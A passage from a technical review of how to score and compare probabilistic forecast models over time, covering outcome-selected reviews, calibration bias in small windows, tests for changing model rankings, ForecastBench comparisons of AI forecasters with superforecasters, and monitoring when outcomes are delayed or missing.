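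The method in *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (Dharamshi, Zou and Witten, 2026) does not require the analyst to describe the search. It adds random noise to each observation to make one copy of the data and subtracts the same noise to make another. The analyst can choose a hypothesis from the first copy in any way, even by looking at a chart. If the hypothesis is true, the analyst can estimate the second copy from the first, and the errors in those estimates should be unrelated to the first copy. A relationship between them is evidence against the hypothesis. The method works for continuous measurements and counts without assuming a particular distribution, so it could suit daily numbers of events, but it requires independent observations.

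Jewell and colleagues' test assumes independent, normally distributed noise with constant variance. An operator can average scores over blocks of perhaps 100 cases so that the averages are roughly normal. Constant variance is harder to achieve because the variance of the Brier score changes with the event rate. *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2024) provides tests for changes in variance, which could at least reveal when this assumption fails.

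### The forecaster's dilemma

People often examine forecasts only after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this practice rewards exaggeration. Its simulated outcomes have an overall variance of 1, of which a third is predictable. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, an uninformed one knows only the overall distribution, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The table gives their average scores on all outcomes and on the highest 5%.

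| Forecaster | Squared error, all | Squared error, highest 5% | Log score, all | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found that this reversal depends on the outcomes being hard to predict. When the forecaster could predict most of the variation, the perfect forecast also scored best on the extreme outcomes.

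The same thing happens with yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose a hospital has ten cases a day with a true event rate of 10%, and reviews only days with at least three events. These make up 7% of all days and have an event rate of 32%. On the reviewed days, a model that forecasts 10% has an average Brier score of 0.267, while one that forecasts 30% scores 0.218. Over all days, the first model does better, scoring 0.09 against 0.13.

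The Brier score is no longer proper when used this way. If a reviewer includes a share a of the events and a share b of the non-events, the forecaster does best by reporting

aq / (aq + b(1 − q)),

where q is the true probability. For a hospital that reviews every death but only a tenth of survivors, the best report for a patient with a 10% risk is 53%. The hospital can restore propriety by giving each reviewed survivor ten times the weight of a death. If it reviews no survivors at all, b is zero, the best report is always 100%, and no weighting can help.

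A window does not create this incentive if someone could have decided whether to include each case before knowing its outcome. Calendar quarters, software versions, wards, all cases with forecasts above 20% and the 500 cases after an alarm meet this condition. Periods with many complaints or deaths, the worst-scoring month, and a segment found and scored on the same outcomes fail it. Lerch and colleagues likewise conclude that selecting cases by forecast is unproblematic but selecting them by outcome is not. An operator who keeps extending the window until the average looks bad will also get a biased average, although an anytime-valid interval would still hold.

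For continuous quantities, an operator who cares most about extremes can score all the cases with a weighted proper score. One such score adds up the Brier scores for exceeding each possible threshold, giving more weight to high thresholds. With this kind of score, the perfect forecaster in the simulation beats the extremist even when only the highest thresholds count. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) gives a similar remedy for single-number forecasts.

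### Miscalibration in small windows

Murphy's decomposition can make a perfect model look miscalibrated even in a window chosen in advance. With few cases, the event frequency in each group of forecasts differs from the true probability by chance. The miscalibration term squares these differences, so they cannot cancel out.

For a group of m cases with a correct forecast p, the expected squared difference is p(1 − p)/m. The decomposition weights each group by its share of the n cases, m/n, so the expected miscalibration of a perfect model is

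the sum of p(1 − p) over all groups, divided by n.

With ten equally filled groups at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the sum is 1.675, so the expected miscalibration is 0.0084 with 200 outcomes and 0.00084 with 2,000. The figure for 200 outcomes is about the same as the miscalibration of a model that is wrong by 9 percentage points on every forecast. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) finds that this kind of bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n for proper scores in general.

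Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard estimates overestimate miscalibration, underestimate outcome uncertainty, and can err in either direction on discrimination. Their correction subtracts an estimate of the chance variation in each group. If the event occurred in a share f of the group's m cases, that estimate is f(1 − f)/(m − 1). They also prove that no decomposition can be completely unbiased.

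The uncorrected estimates also make recalibration look more useful than it is. With 200 outcomes, replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its group would appear to improve the perfect model's Brier score from 0.168 to 0.159, but on new cases the recalibrated forecasts would score about 0.176. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns of this false optimism and recommends better estimators for both the Brier score and the log score.

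A corrected estimate can be slightly negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. Rounding negative values up to zero would bring back part of the bias. The review also notes that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

Using fewer groups reduces the bias but can hide errors. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) explains that overestimates and underestimates can cancel within a wide group. Once the groups are narrow enough to reveal an error, narrowing them further only weakens the test. According to the paper's formula, the number of outcomes needed for the same sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of groups, so four times as many groups require twice as many outcomes. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) finds the same relationship for the corrected estimate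 of squared calibration error, but the uncorrected estimate needs outcomes in proportion to the number of groups.

Fitting a curve instead of using groups does not remove the problem. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) fitted an isotonic regression to a test sample and estimated miscalibration on the same sample. Two formulas that agree in theory gave 0.99, which was too low, and 1.26, which was too high. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) recommends a straight-line recalibration, which fits only two numbers. In the example with 200 outcomes, this would reduce the bias from 0.0084 to about 0.0014, though a straight line cannot capture every kind of error.

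None of these corrections accounts for the choice of window. For the model that always forecasts 10%, the expected measured miscalibration is 0.0009 in a typical window of 100 cases and about four times that in the worst of 20 such windows. Subtracting 0.0009 from the worst window's figure would leave most of the excess.

### How many outcomes a window needs

The number of cases needed depends on what the operator wants to learn. The table gives approximate figures for a model that forecasts 10%, assuming independent cases and a window chosen in advance. "Detect" means an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, and "estimate" refers to a 95% confidence interval.

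| Aim | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise in the event rate from 10% to 30% | 25 |
| Estimate a rate of about 10% to within 5 points | 140 |
| Detect a rise from 10% to 15% | 320 |
| Estimate a rate of about 10% to within 2 points | 860 |
| Estimate the average Brier score to within 0.01 | 2,200 |

A few hundred outcomes are enough to check whether forecasts are roughly right on average, but a ten-group calibration analysis needs about 2,000. For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of cases. Estimating a rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 events, or about 10,000 cases if the rate is 1%.

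Dependence between outcomes can increase these numbers enormously. If each patient contributes m entries and the scores of any two entries for the same patient have a correlation of c, then n entries are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. BEACON's 223,840 entries came from 212 admissions. If c were 0.5, they would be worth about 420 independent entries, and even if it were only 0.1, about 2,100.

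Correlation over time has a similar effect. With the correlation of 0.53 that Grantham and colleagues found between successive temperature deviations, an operator would need about 450 outcomes instead of 140.

Overlapping forecast periods also make scores dependent. Suppose a model forecasts every day whether a hospital will run out of beds within the next 30 days. Successive forecast periods share 29 days, so scores up to 29 days apart can be correlated even if the forecasts are ideal. Lerch and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the variance of an average score in such cases. One includes the covariances between all scores whose forecast periods overlap. The other sets the maximum lag from the number of scores alone. For a year of daily scores, that lag would be at most four days, so the first method is the better choice for this hospital.

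### What to report beside the score

A reader needs the dates of the window, the numbers of cases, events and separate patients in it, and the score of a simple reference forecast. The report should also say how the operator chose the window, which data the search used, and how many windows or penalties were tried. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether the window was chosen in advance or was the worst of 20.

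For the running example, an adequate statement would be: "We searched the odd-numbered cases for changes in the event rate, using the BIC penalty, and found one, after case 600. The 200 even-numbered cases after that point, each from a different patient, included 60 events. The model's Brier score on them was 0.25 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.30), compared with 0.21 for a constant forecast of 30%. Miscalibration was 0.039 after correction for sample size." If moving the cut to the earliest or latest plausible date changes the score noticeably, the statement should also give those scores.

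## Comparing two models whose ranking changes over time

An operator deciding whether to replace a model needs to compare its scores with those of the alternative. If both models forecast the same cases, the difference between their scores is easier to interpret than either score alone. But the models' ranking may reverse after a changepoint, and an average over both regimes can hide this.

### Score differences on the same cases

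Suppose one model forecasts p and a rival forecasts r for an event with true probability q. Both expected Brier scores contain the outcome uncertainty q(1 − q), so it cancels when the operator subtracts one from the other:

expected difference = (p − q)² − (r − q)².

A negative difference means the first model scored better. If the rival in the running example forecasts 30% for every case, the expected difference is −0.04 while the true rate is 10% and +0.04 once it is 30%. If the two regimes are equally long, the average is zero, even though the first model was better before the change and the rival was better after it.

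Under the Brier score, the model whose forecast is closer to the true rate scores better on average, so models that forecast 10% and 30% tie when the true rate is 20%. Under the log score, they tie at about 18.6%. At a true rate of 19%, the model that forecasts 10% therefore does better on the Brier score, and the model that forecasts 30% does better on the log score.

Scoring both models on the same cases also removes noise. In the second regime, about 165 shared cases give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level, while separate cases would require about 820 per model. The difference in scores does not show whether either model forecasts well, so the operator still needs the individual scores.

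### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test for a difference in average scores in 1995. As Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, set it out, the statistic is

t = √n × average difference / σ,

where n is the number of cases. The square of σ is the long-run variance, which adds the covariances between neighbouring differences to the ordinary variance. The result is significant at the 5% level if t lies outside ±1.96.

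The 1,000-case record from the section on finished records had 60 events in the first 600 cases and 120 in the last 400. Over the whole record, the average difference between the two models is −0.008, which slightly favours the model that forecasts 10%. If the cases are independent, t is −1.6, so the difference is not significant. On the first 600 cases alone, t is −8.2, which favours the same model, but on the last 400 it is +4.4, which favours its rival. The rival is therefore the better choice for an operator choosing a model for the next month, unless the old conditions seem likely to return.

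A changing difference also distorts the test. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that in this case the usual estimate of the long-run variance grows without limit as the record gets longer. The estimate measures each difference from the average of the whole record. In the running example, nearly all neighbouring cases belong to the same regime, so their expected differences lie on the same side of that average, and this appears in the estimate as correlation.

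With two equally long regimes, the correct variance is 0.024. An operator who allows for correlation across 30 neighbouring cases would get about 0.072, three times as much. The true average difference here is zero, and with the larger variance a nominal 5% test would reject that hypothesis less than 0.1% of the time. The larger variance can also make the test miss a real difference in the averages.

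Harvey and colleagues instead measure each difference from a local average, which restores the test's intended error rate and power. It still tests the average over the whole record, so it cannot detect a reversal that cancels out.

### Looking for a reversal

Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, warn that a policymaker may choose the model with the better historical average even though its competitor has been more accurate recently. In their simulated examples, a simple autoregression does better early on and a more elaborate economic model does better later. Averaged over the whole period, the two models appear equally good in one example, and the autoregression appears better in the other.

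Their fluctuation test is a moving version of the Diebold-Mariano test. The analyst slides a window of m cases along the record and computes

√m × average difference in the window / σ

at each position, with σ estimated from the whole record. The hypothesis is that the models have equal expected scores at every point in time. The analyst rejects it if the curve crosses either of two boundary lines, which lie further out than ±1.96 because the window takes many positions. The chart also indicates which model was ahead and when.

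With a window of 300 cases in the 1,000-case record, the curve would reach about −4.5 in the first regime and +4.5 in the second, ignoring chance variation. The 5% boundaries are at about ±3, so the curve would cross both and the test would detect the reversal.

Giacomini and Rossi also propose a test for a single change, which later work calls the one-time reversal test. Its statistic has two parts. One is the square of the Diebold-Mariano statistic, which detects a constant advantage. The other measures how much the average difference changes at a given date, and the analyst uses the date that makes it largest. In the 1,000-case record the parts are 2.7 and 65, so nearly all the evidence comes from the change.

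Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, found a serious weakness in both tests. Giacomini and Rossi had assumed in their simulations that successive score differences were uncorrelated. When Martins and Perron simulated strongly correlated differences and corrected for only two lags, the tests had a false-positive rate of nearly 70% instead of the intended 5%. But an adequate correction brings back the problem that Harvey and colleagues describe, because the reversal then enters the estimate of σ as correlation.

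In the worked example, allowing for correlation across 30 cases would raise σ from 0.154 to 0.26. The fluctuation curve would then peak at about 2.7 and never reach the boundary. A larger reversal would not necessarily bring the curve to the boundary, since it would increase σ along with the differences.

In Martins and Perron's simulations, when the ranking changed a third of the way through the record and the window covered 30% of it, the fluctuation test detected the change at most about 90% of the time, however large the change was. With a window covering 70%, the maximum was about 37%. The maximum for the one-time reversal test was about 60%.

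They recommend an ordinary test for a changepoint in the average score difference. For each date in the middle 70% of the record, the sup-Wald test compares the fit of two averages, one before the date and one after, with the fit of a single average. It estimates the noise, σ, after allowing for the change, so it counts less of the reversal as noise. In the worked example the statistic is about 70, against a critical value of just under 9, and allowing for correlation makes little difference. A related test, UDmax, allows for up to five changes. It was the most reliable test in the simulations, and its detection rate approached 100% as the change grew.

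These tests cannot detect an advantage that stays constant. Martins and Perron therefore suggest testing for a change first and, if that test finds none, testing whether the average difference is zero. The chance that at least one of the two tests gives a false positive is nearly 10%. The rate they report for the procedure, slightly below 5%, counts only the second test. An operator could run each test at 2.5% to bring the total down to about 5%.

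A significant change in relative accuracy does not show that either model was significantly better at any time. Martins and Perron compared two forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate, one based on the difference in interest rates between the countries and the other assuming no change. With a score adjusted for the noise in estimating the first model, both recommended tests found a change in relative accuracy, significant at the 1% level, and dated it to September 1990. The interest-rate model had the better average score before that date and the worse one after it, but a test of its earlier advantage gave a t-statistic of only 0.33.

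### Brief shocks

An extreme event that lasts only a few cases can also defeat these tests. Suppose one score difference, D, is so large that all the others are negligible. The average difference is D/n and σ is about D/√n, so

t = √n × (D/n) / (D/√n) = 1.

The result is never significant, however large D is. Iacone and colleagues prove a general version of this and argue that the fluctuation test has much the same problem.

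Iacone and colleagues compared professional forecasters' estimates of quarterly growth in US nominal GDP with a naive benchmark. Both the Diebold-Mariano test and the fluctuation test favoured the professionals when the Covid quarters were left out, but neither did when they were included. Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving short periods of extreme instability out of the main comparison. If the date of the event is known, the analyst can test it separately by checking whether its score difference is unusually far from the average compared with the differences in normal periods.

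The log score can cause the same problem even when nothing unusual happens. Suppose a rival's log score is better by an average of 0.03 over 1,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that t is 3.2. If the rival then gives a probability of one in a million to an event that happens, and the other model gives it 10%, t falls to about 1.2. The operator should not drop this case, because the extreme forecast is the rival's mistake. It would be better to report both the rival's usual advantage and its single failure.

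### The average difference so far

The tests above assume that the analyst examines a finished record. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, let an operator compare two forecasters continuously and stop at any time. They estimate the average expected score difference up to the present,

Δ(t) = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₜ) / t,

where each δ is the expected difference for one case, given everything that came before it. This average may change with every case. A confidence sequence, the kind of interval described in the section on live detection, contains Δ(t) at all times simultaneously with a probability of, for example, 95%.

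The method assumes only that the scores have known limits, and nothing about how the outcomes arise or how the forecasters work. The interval is narrower when the differences vary little, as they do when two models usually make similar forecasts.

Choe and Ramdas suggest capping the log score and acknowledge that the capped score is no longer proper. They also offer a normalized score that keeps the difference between the two models' scores within limits.

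They illustrate the problem with the 2019 World Series, which the Washington Nationals won by four games to three. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight gave the Nationals a higher chance than the betting odds did in all seven games, so it scored better in the four games they won and worse in the three they lost. The average Brier scores were 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight and 0.295 for the odds. Seven games are far too few to separate skill from luck, and an imaginary Nationals fan who gave the team a 60% to 80% chance in every game would have beaten both with a score of 0.274.

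Choe and Ramdas then compared FiveThirtyEight with the betting odds on 25,165 major-league games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the 95% confidence sequence showed that the odds had been better on average. The guarantee covers all the games simultaneously, so someone who checked after every game could have relied on that conclusion. The odds were not necessarily better in every season.

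Like the running averages discussed earlier, Δ(t) responds slowly to a change. If a model leads by an average of 0.04 over 10,000 cases and then starts to trail by 0.04, Δ(t) takes another 10,000 cases to reach zero. An operator who suspects a change can start a new confidence sequence on a date fixed without looking at the scores, such as the first day of each quarter. The operator can also use Han and colleagues' adaptive windows, described earlier, to choose between the models based on recent cases.

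Henzi and Ziegel (2022) also developed a test that allows continuous monitoring, but its hypothesis is that one forecaster is never better than the other. Choe and Ramdas call this a strong hypothesis and their own, which concerns the average, a weak one. In their example, one forecaster has an advantage of 0.1 every Sunday and a disadvantage of 1 every day from Monday to Saturday. The strong hypothesis that this forecaster is never better is false because of the Sundays, and a test that bet only on Sundays would reject it, although the forecaster is much worse on average.

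Choe and Ramdas think the strong hypothesis makes sense when one forecaster should always be at least as good as the other, for example because the same person built both models and gave one more information. It could also be useful to an operator who wants to know whether a new model has ever overtaken the old one. In the running example, the rival's success after the change is evidence against the strong hypothesis long before the average difference changes sign, but it would not show that the rival is still ahead.

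### Language models that answer different questions

Language models that forecast world events often cannot be compared on the same questions, because new models come out every few months and the questions that older models answered have by then been settled. A model's score also depends heavily on which questions it answered. In a comparison of seven models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores to the questions and 0.5% to the models.

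This would not matter if everyone answered the same questions. Wilson's tournaments, for instance, put the same questions to professional forecasters and a team of bots. Wilson reports that the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. Each figure is a direct comparison for that season. The trend is less certain because the questions changed from season to season, and the small improvement between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

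ForecastBench sets 500 new questions every two weeks, half of them from prediction markets and similar platforms and half generated from public data. To compare forecasters who answered different questions, it adjusts each score for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

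In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that the benchmark estimates the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market price. For questions from public data, the benchmark fits one number for each forecaster and one for each question, so that their sums match the observed scores as closely as possible.

The second method links forecasters who have no questions in common. Suppose model A beats model C by 0.02 on spring questions, and C beats model B by 0.01 on autumn questions. Adding these margins gives an estimate that A would beat B by 0.03. This assumes that C was equally good in both seasons. If C's knowledge had gone out of date and made its autumn scores 0.01 worse, the autumn questions would look 0.01 harder than they were, and B would be rated 0.01 too highly. ForecastBench reduces this risk by leaving models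 out of the difficulty estimates more than a year after their training data end.

The adjustment also assumes that a question is equally hard for every model. In the running example, suppose the model that forecasts 10% answers only questions from the first regime and its rival answers only questions from the second. If a question's difficulty is defined as its outcome uncertainty, both models get the same adjusted score. Yet if both had answered the same set of questions, from either regime, one would have led by 0.04. This difference cannot be detected with a single difficulty number per question, because the ranking depends on the regime.

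Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used 423,396 forecasts for market questions to test a similar assumption, that a question's difficulty affects all forecasters equally. If it did, other forecasters' Brier scores would rise by 0.1 when the market's rose by 0.1. They rose by only about 0.067 on average, so forecasters did better relative to the market on questions where the market scored worse. A forecaster who happened to get many such questions would have an advantage, but Dominus estimated that this would change the superforecasters' score by only about 0.0006.

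### What the ForecastBench results support

In July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to tests of equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference in either direction. Cassi's system also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

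The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those questions their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market price's was 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173 for the superforecasters. Cassi's system led the market by 0.0220 on a mostly different set of questions. Dominus's 95% intervals for these leads are 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters and 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi's system, so the 0.0047 difference between the leads is much too small to show which forecaster is better.

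Comparing both with the market avoids the chain of intermediate models, but it assumes that the market was equally accurate in both periods. If prices had become less accurate by 0.005 since 2024, that alone could explain a gap of this size, because Cassi's system would have been compared with less accurate prices.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on teamwork and updating. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable because the benchmark compares AI systems with forecasts that may not have been the superforecasters' best. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would allow a direct comparison on shared questions.

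Readers should also avoid comparing the published headline scores from different dates. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √average Brier score) × 100.

On the index, a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The Forecasting Research Institute originally described the index as strictly proper, but has acknowledged that this was a mistake. The score for a single question depends on the absolute error, which rewards extreme forecasts. The mistake does not affect the ranking, because the benchmark averages the adjusted Brier scores before applying the formula.

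The level of the index depends on the average difficulty of all the questions so far. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The index fell because the benchmark adds the average market Brier score in the pool to everyone's score, and that average had risen by about 37%. Comparing the superforecasters' April figure with an AI system's August figure would have greatly overestimated the superforecasters' advantage.

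Two systems that answered the same questions in the same round can be compared without adjusting their scores. For systems from nearby rounds, the adjusted scores support a rough ranking if many of the same models took part in both rounds. For systems tested two years apart on few or no shared questions, the adjusted scores can show that the two are roughly level or far apart, but not which is ahead when they are close.

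## Outcomes that are late, missing or altered by the model

The scores, tests and comparisons described so far assume that each outcome arrives soon after the forecast and does not depend on it. In hospitals, banks and subscription businesses, one or both of these assumptions often fail.

### Waiting for outcomes

Suppose a hospital forecasts the chance that a patient it sends home will be readmitted within 30 days. Staff record a readmission on the day it happens, but they have to wait until day 30 to record that a patient wasn't readmitted. So ten days after a group of patients goes home, the only known outcomes are readmissions. A model that correctly gave everyone a 10% chance has a Brier score of 0.81 on each readmitted patient, although its expected score for the whole group is 0.09.

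If the hospital averages new and old patients together, the error is smaller but harder to notice. Suppose it sends home ten patients a day, and readmissions are spread evenly over the 30 days. Of the 600 patients from the latest 60 days, the hospital knows the outcomes of 315, including 45 readmissions. Their average score is 0.124, so the model appears to have become moderately worse even though it is still correct.

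Counting every open case as a non-event has the opposite effect and gives a score of 0.07. It can also hide a real change. If the true rate rises from 10% to 30% and a third of readmissions happen by day 10, then 10% of the patients will have come back by that day, and the old forecast will seem correct.

The simplest remedy is to wait until all the outcomes in a group of patients are due before scoring any of them, even those already known. This delays detection. In the running example, CUSUM needs about 45 outcomes to detect the change. At ten patients a day, that many patients arrive in four or five days, but the first outcome takes 30 days, so about 345 patients have received a forecast that is too low by the time of the alarm. A hospital with 100 patients a day would still wait more than 30 days, and over 3,000 of its patients would have received forecasts that were too low.

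An operator who knows when events usually happen can check sooner. Among 100 patients with a forecast of 10%, the hospital should expect three or four readmissions by day 10. If the rate has risen to 30%, it will see about ten, and the probability of ten or more would be 0.2% if the rate were still 10%. However, this check can raise a false alarm if readmissions start to come earlier but their total stays the same. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, found that calibration drift was a consistent early sign of failure. It argues that partial or delayed outcomes can support regular calibration checks if the operator plans for them.

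Forecasting questions can have the same problem. A question such as "Will this law pass before the end of the year?" can settle before the deadline only if the answer is "yes". A benchmark that scores such questions as soon as they settle will favour models that lean towards "yes".

### Estimating a score from a few known outcomes

Sometimes an operator can find out any outcome immediately but can't afford to do so for every case. A company may have to pay people to check a language model's answers, for example. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few checked cases with many unchecked ones, for which a second model guesses the outcome. The estimated score is

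average score on unchecked cases, using guessed outcomes

\+ average over checked cases of (score with true outcome − score with guessed outcome).

Suppose an AI grader flags errors in 12% of 1,500 answers. People check 100 other answers and find errors in 15, while the grader flags 11 of the same 100. The grader's rate is 4 percentage points too low on the checked answers, so the estimated error rate is 12% + 4% = 16%. If the people and the grader disagreed on six of the 100 answers, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when using only the people's checks.

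The correction removes the grader's average bias, however bad the grader is. A bad grader can still add noise, so the method multiplies the guessed scores in both lines by a weight estimated from earlier rounds. The weight is close to zero if the guesses are uninformative.

The researchers call the resulting false-alarm guarantee assumption-free, but it requires the checked cases to be a random sample of the current ones. The method therefore helps when outcomes are expensive to obtain, but not when they are late. A hospital cannot pay to learn today whether a patient will return in three weeks, and early readmissions are not a random sample.

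In the experiments, each step supplied one checked case and 15 unchecked ones, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm was limited to a generous 25%. One test gradually added noise to the photographs that an image classifier had to identify. The classifier's average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the checked cases raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no true outcomes and relied on assumptions about the classifier's calibration never raised an alarm.

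In another test, a language model began to receive harder questions. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the unchecked cases and step 530 without them. Using these cases thus shortened the delay by 12%, compared with 20% in the first test. Better guesses shorten the delay more. The average alarm came at step 509 with a small Qwen model as the grader and at step 450 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

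### Monitoring without outcomes

Without outcomes, a monitor cannot detect concept drift that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. The model computes its forecasts from the inputs, so the distribution of the forecasts stays the same too. The drift therefore changes nothing the monitor can observe, and the probability of an alarm is the same with or without it. In the running example, if the event rate rises from 10% to 30% while the inputs stay the same, a monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm, however many inputs and forecasts it collects.

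A method that uses only inputs or forecasts therefore has to assume something about how the relation between inputs and outcomes can change. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, assume pure label shift, so that only the proportions of cases with and without the event change. If the classifier's forecasts were correct before the change, the probability of seeing a case with forecast p is multiplied by

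p × (new rate / old rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − new rate) / (1 − old rate).

CUSUM can add up the logarithms of these ratios instead of waiting for outcomes. If the rate rises from 10% to 30%, the ratio is 3p + 0.778(1 − p). At p = 1 the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is 1.099, the same amount that CUSUM adds for a known event. At p = 10% the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so a model that forecasts 10% for every case provides no evidence of the change, even under pure label shift.

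The single-test sepsis model from an earlier section is more useful. If the sepsis rate rises from 10% to 20%, the share of positive tests rises from 26% to 32%. With a threshold of ln(1000), CUSUM would need about 770 patients to detect this change from their forecasts, but only about 160 from their outcomes. If outcomes took 30 days to arrive, a hospital with 100 patients a day would detect the change after about 8 days from forecasts and 32 from outcomes. With ten patients a day, it would take about 77 days from forecasts and 46 from outcomes. The hospital could run both monitors and divide the permitted false alarms between them.

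Evans and G'Sell tested their method on records of 5,720 children with fever at three hospitals in Vietnam, 30% of whom had dengue. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the children, using information such as age, temperature and white blood cell count. It had an AUC of about 0.8. They then resampled the others to simulate an outbreak in which the share with dengue jumped to 68%. With an average of 500 patients between false alarms, CUSUM took about 12 patients to detect the outbreak from the children's true status, 19 from a rapid test and 26 from the classifier's forecasts. CUSUM did equally well when they specified only that the new rate would lie between 60% and 80%.

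The researchers also simulated violations of the assumption. In each simulation, the event rate rose from 40% to 70%, and false alarms were again an average of 500 cases apart. In three of the simulations, the appearance of the two groups also changed.

| Change in the two groups | Average delay |
|---|---|
| None (pure label shift) | 29 |
| They become more alike | 70 |
| They become identical | 184 |
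| They become more alike and swap places | 541 |

In the last simulation the average delay was longer than the usual time to a false alarm, so the monitor was useless. A method given exactly how the data would change needed only 23 to 29 cases in all four simulations. The monitor could also raise a false alarm for a dengue outbreak if another illness with similar symptoms spread among the children, because the forecasts would rise.

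### Reproducing a change on old data

A change in the recorded inputs can also come from a fault in the software that collects them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which customers will not renew their subscriptions, partly from how much they listen. If recorded listening falls, customers may be losing interest, or the software may have failed to match some customers with their listening data and entered zeros instead. The records can look the same in both cases, but more customers are likely to leave only if they are losing interest.

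Two existing methods estimate a model's current performance from old cases with known outcomes. One gives more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones, which is right if the customers have changed. The other, optimal transport, matches current records to old ones and assumes that the outcomes stayed the same, which is right if the way customers' data are recorded has changed. The table shows each method's average error when Leest and colleagues used it to estimate the model's F1 score, which measures classification quality from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false positives.

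| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both had changed, each method did worse than simply assuming that nothing had.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two kinds of change separately. Suppose the operator finds from the software's logs that age is now missing for 60% of customers. The operator deletes the age of a random 60% of old customers and fills the gaps as the live software does. The operator then reweights the old customers to match the current ones, using only variables that the fault didn't affect. The model makes forecasts from the altered records, and the operator scores those forecasts against the known outcomes. Leest and colleagues report measures such as accuracy and AUC, but an operator could compute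 a Brier score in the same way.

This works only if the faults can be identified from the logs and the old data cover the kinds of customers seen now. Among customers with the same values of the unaffected variables, the distribution of everything else, including the risk of leaving, must also be the same as before. Concept drift would violate this last condition.

The researchers tested the method on real data sets with simulated faults. On twelve public data sets with missing values, the method's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. On the streaming data, the corresponding errors were 3.0, 4.9 and 13.5 points.

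They also followed the streaming model for twelve weeks, with five simulated faults and outcomes that arrived after 37 days. The method had a lower average error than reweighting but missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The decline also occurred without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown. An operator who relied on the estimate would have learned of the decline only when the outcomes arrived.

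The method can also estimate how much a repair would help, by removing one fault and running the test again. In week 6, the software failed to find many customers' profiles, but fixing this would have helped little. In week 9, the most valuable repair was correcting amounts of money recorded in the wrong units. The method identified this repair but underestimated its benefit.

### A data failure at the Mayo Clinic

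The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota uses a model to predict which hospital patients will need a palliative care consultation within seven days. In *Bayes Watch*, Murph, Storlie and colleagues (2023) developed a method for finding changepoints in the inputs to this model. The method assigns each day to a regime and estimates the probability of a changepoint between any two days. It also tracks which values are missing, and after finding a changepoint it ranks the variables by how much they contributed to it.

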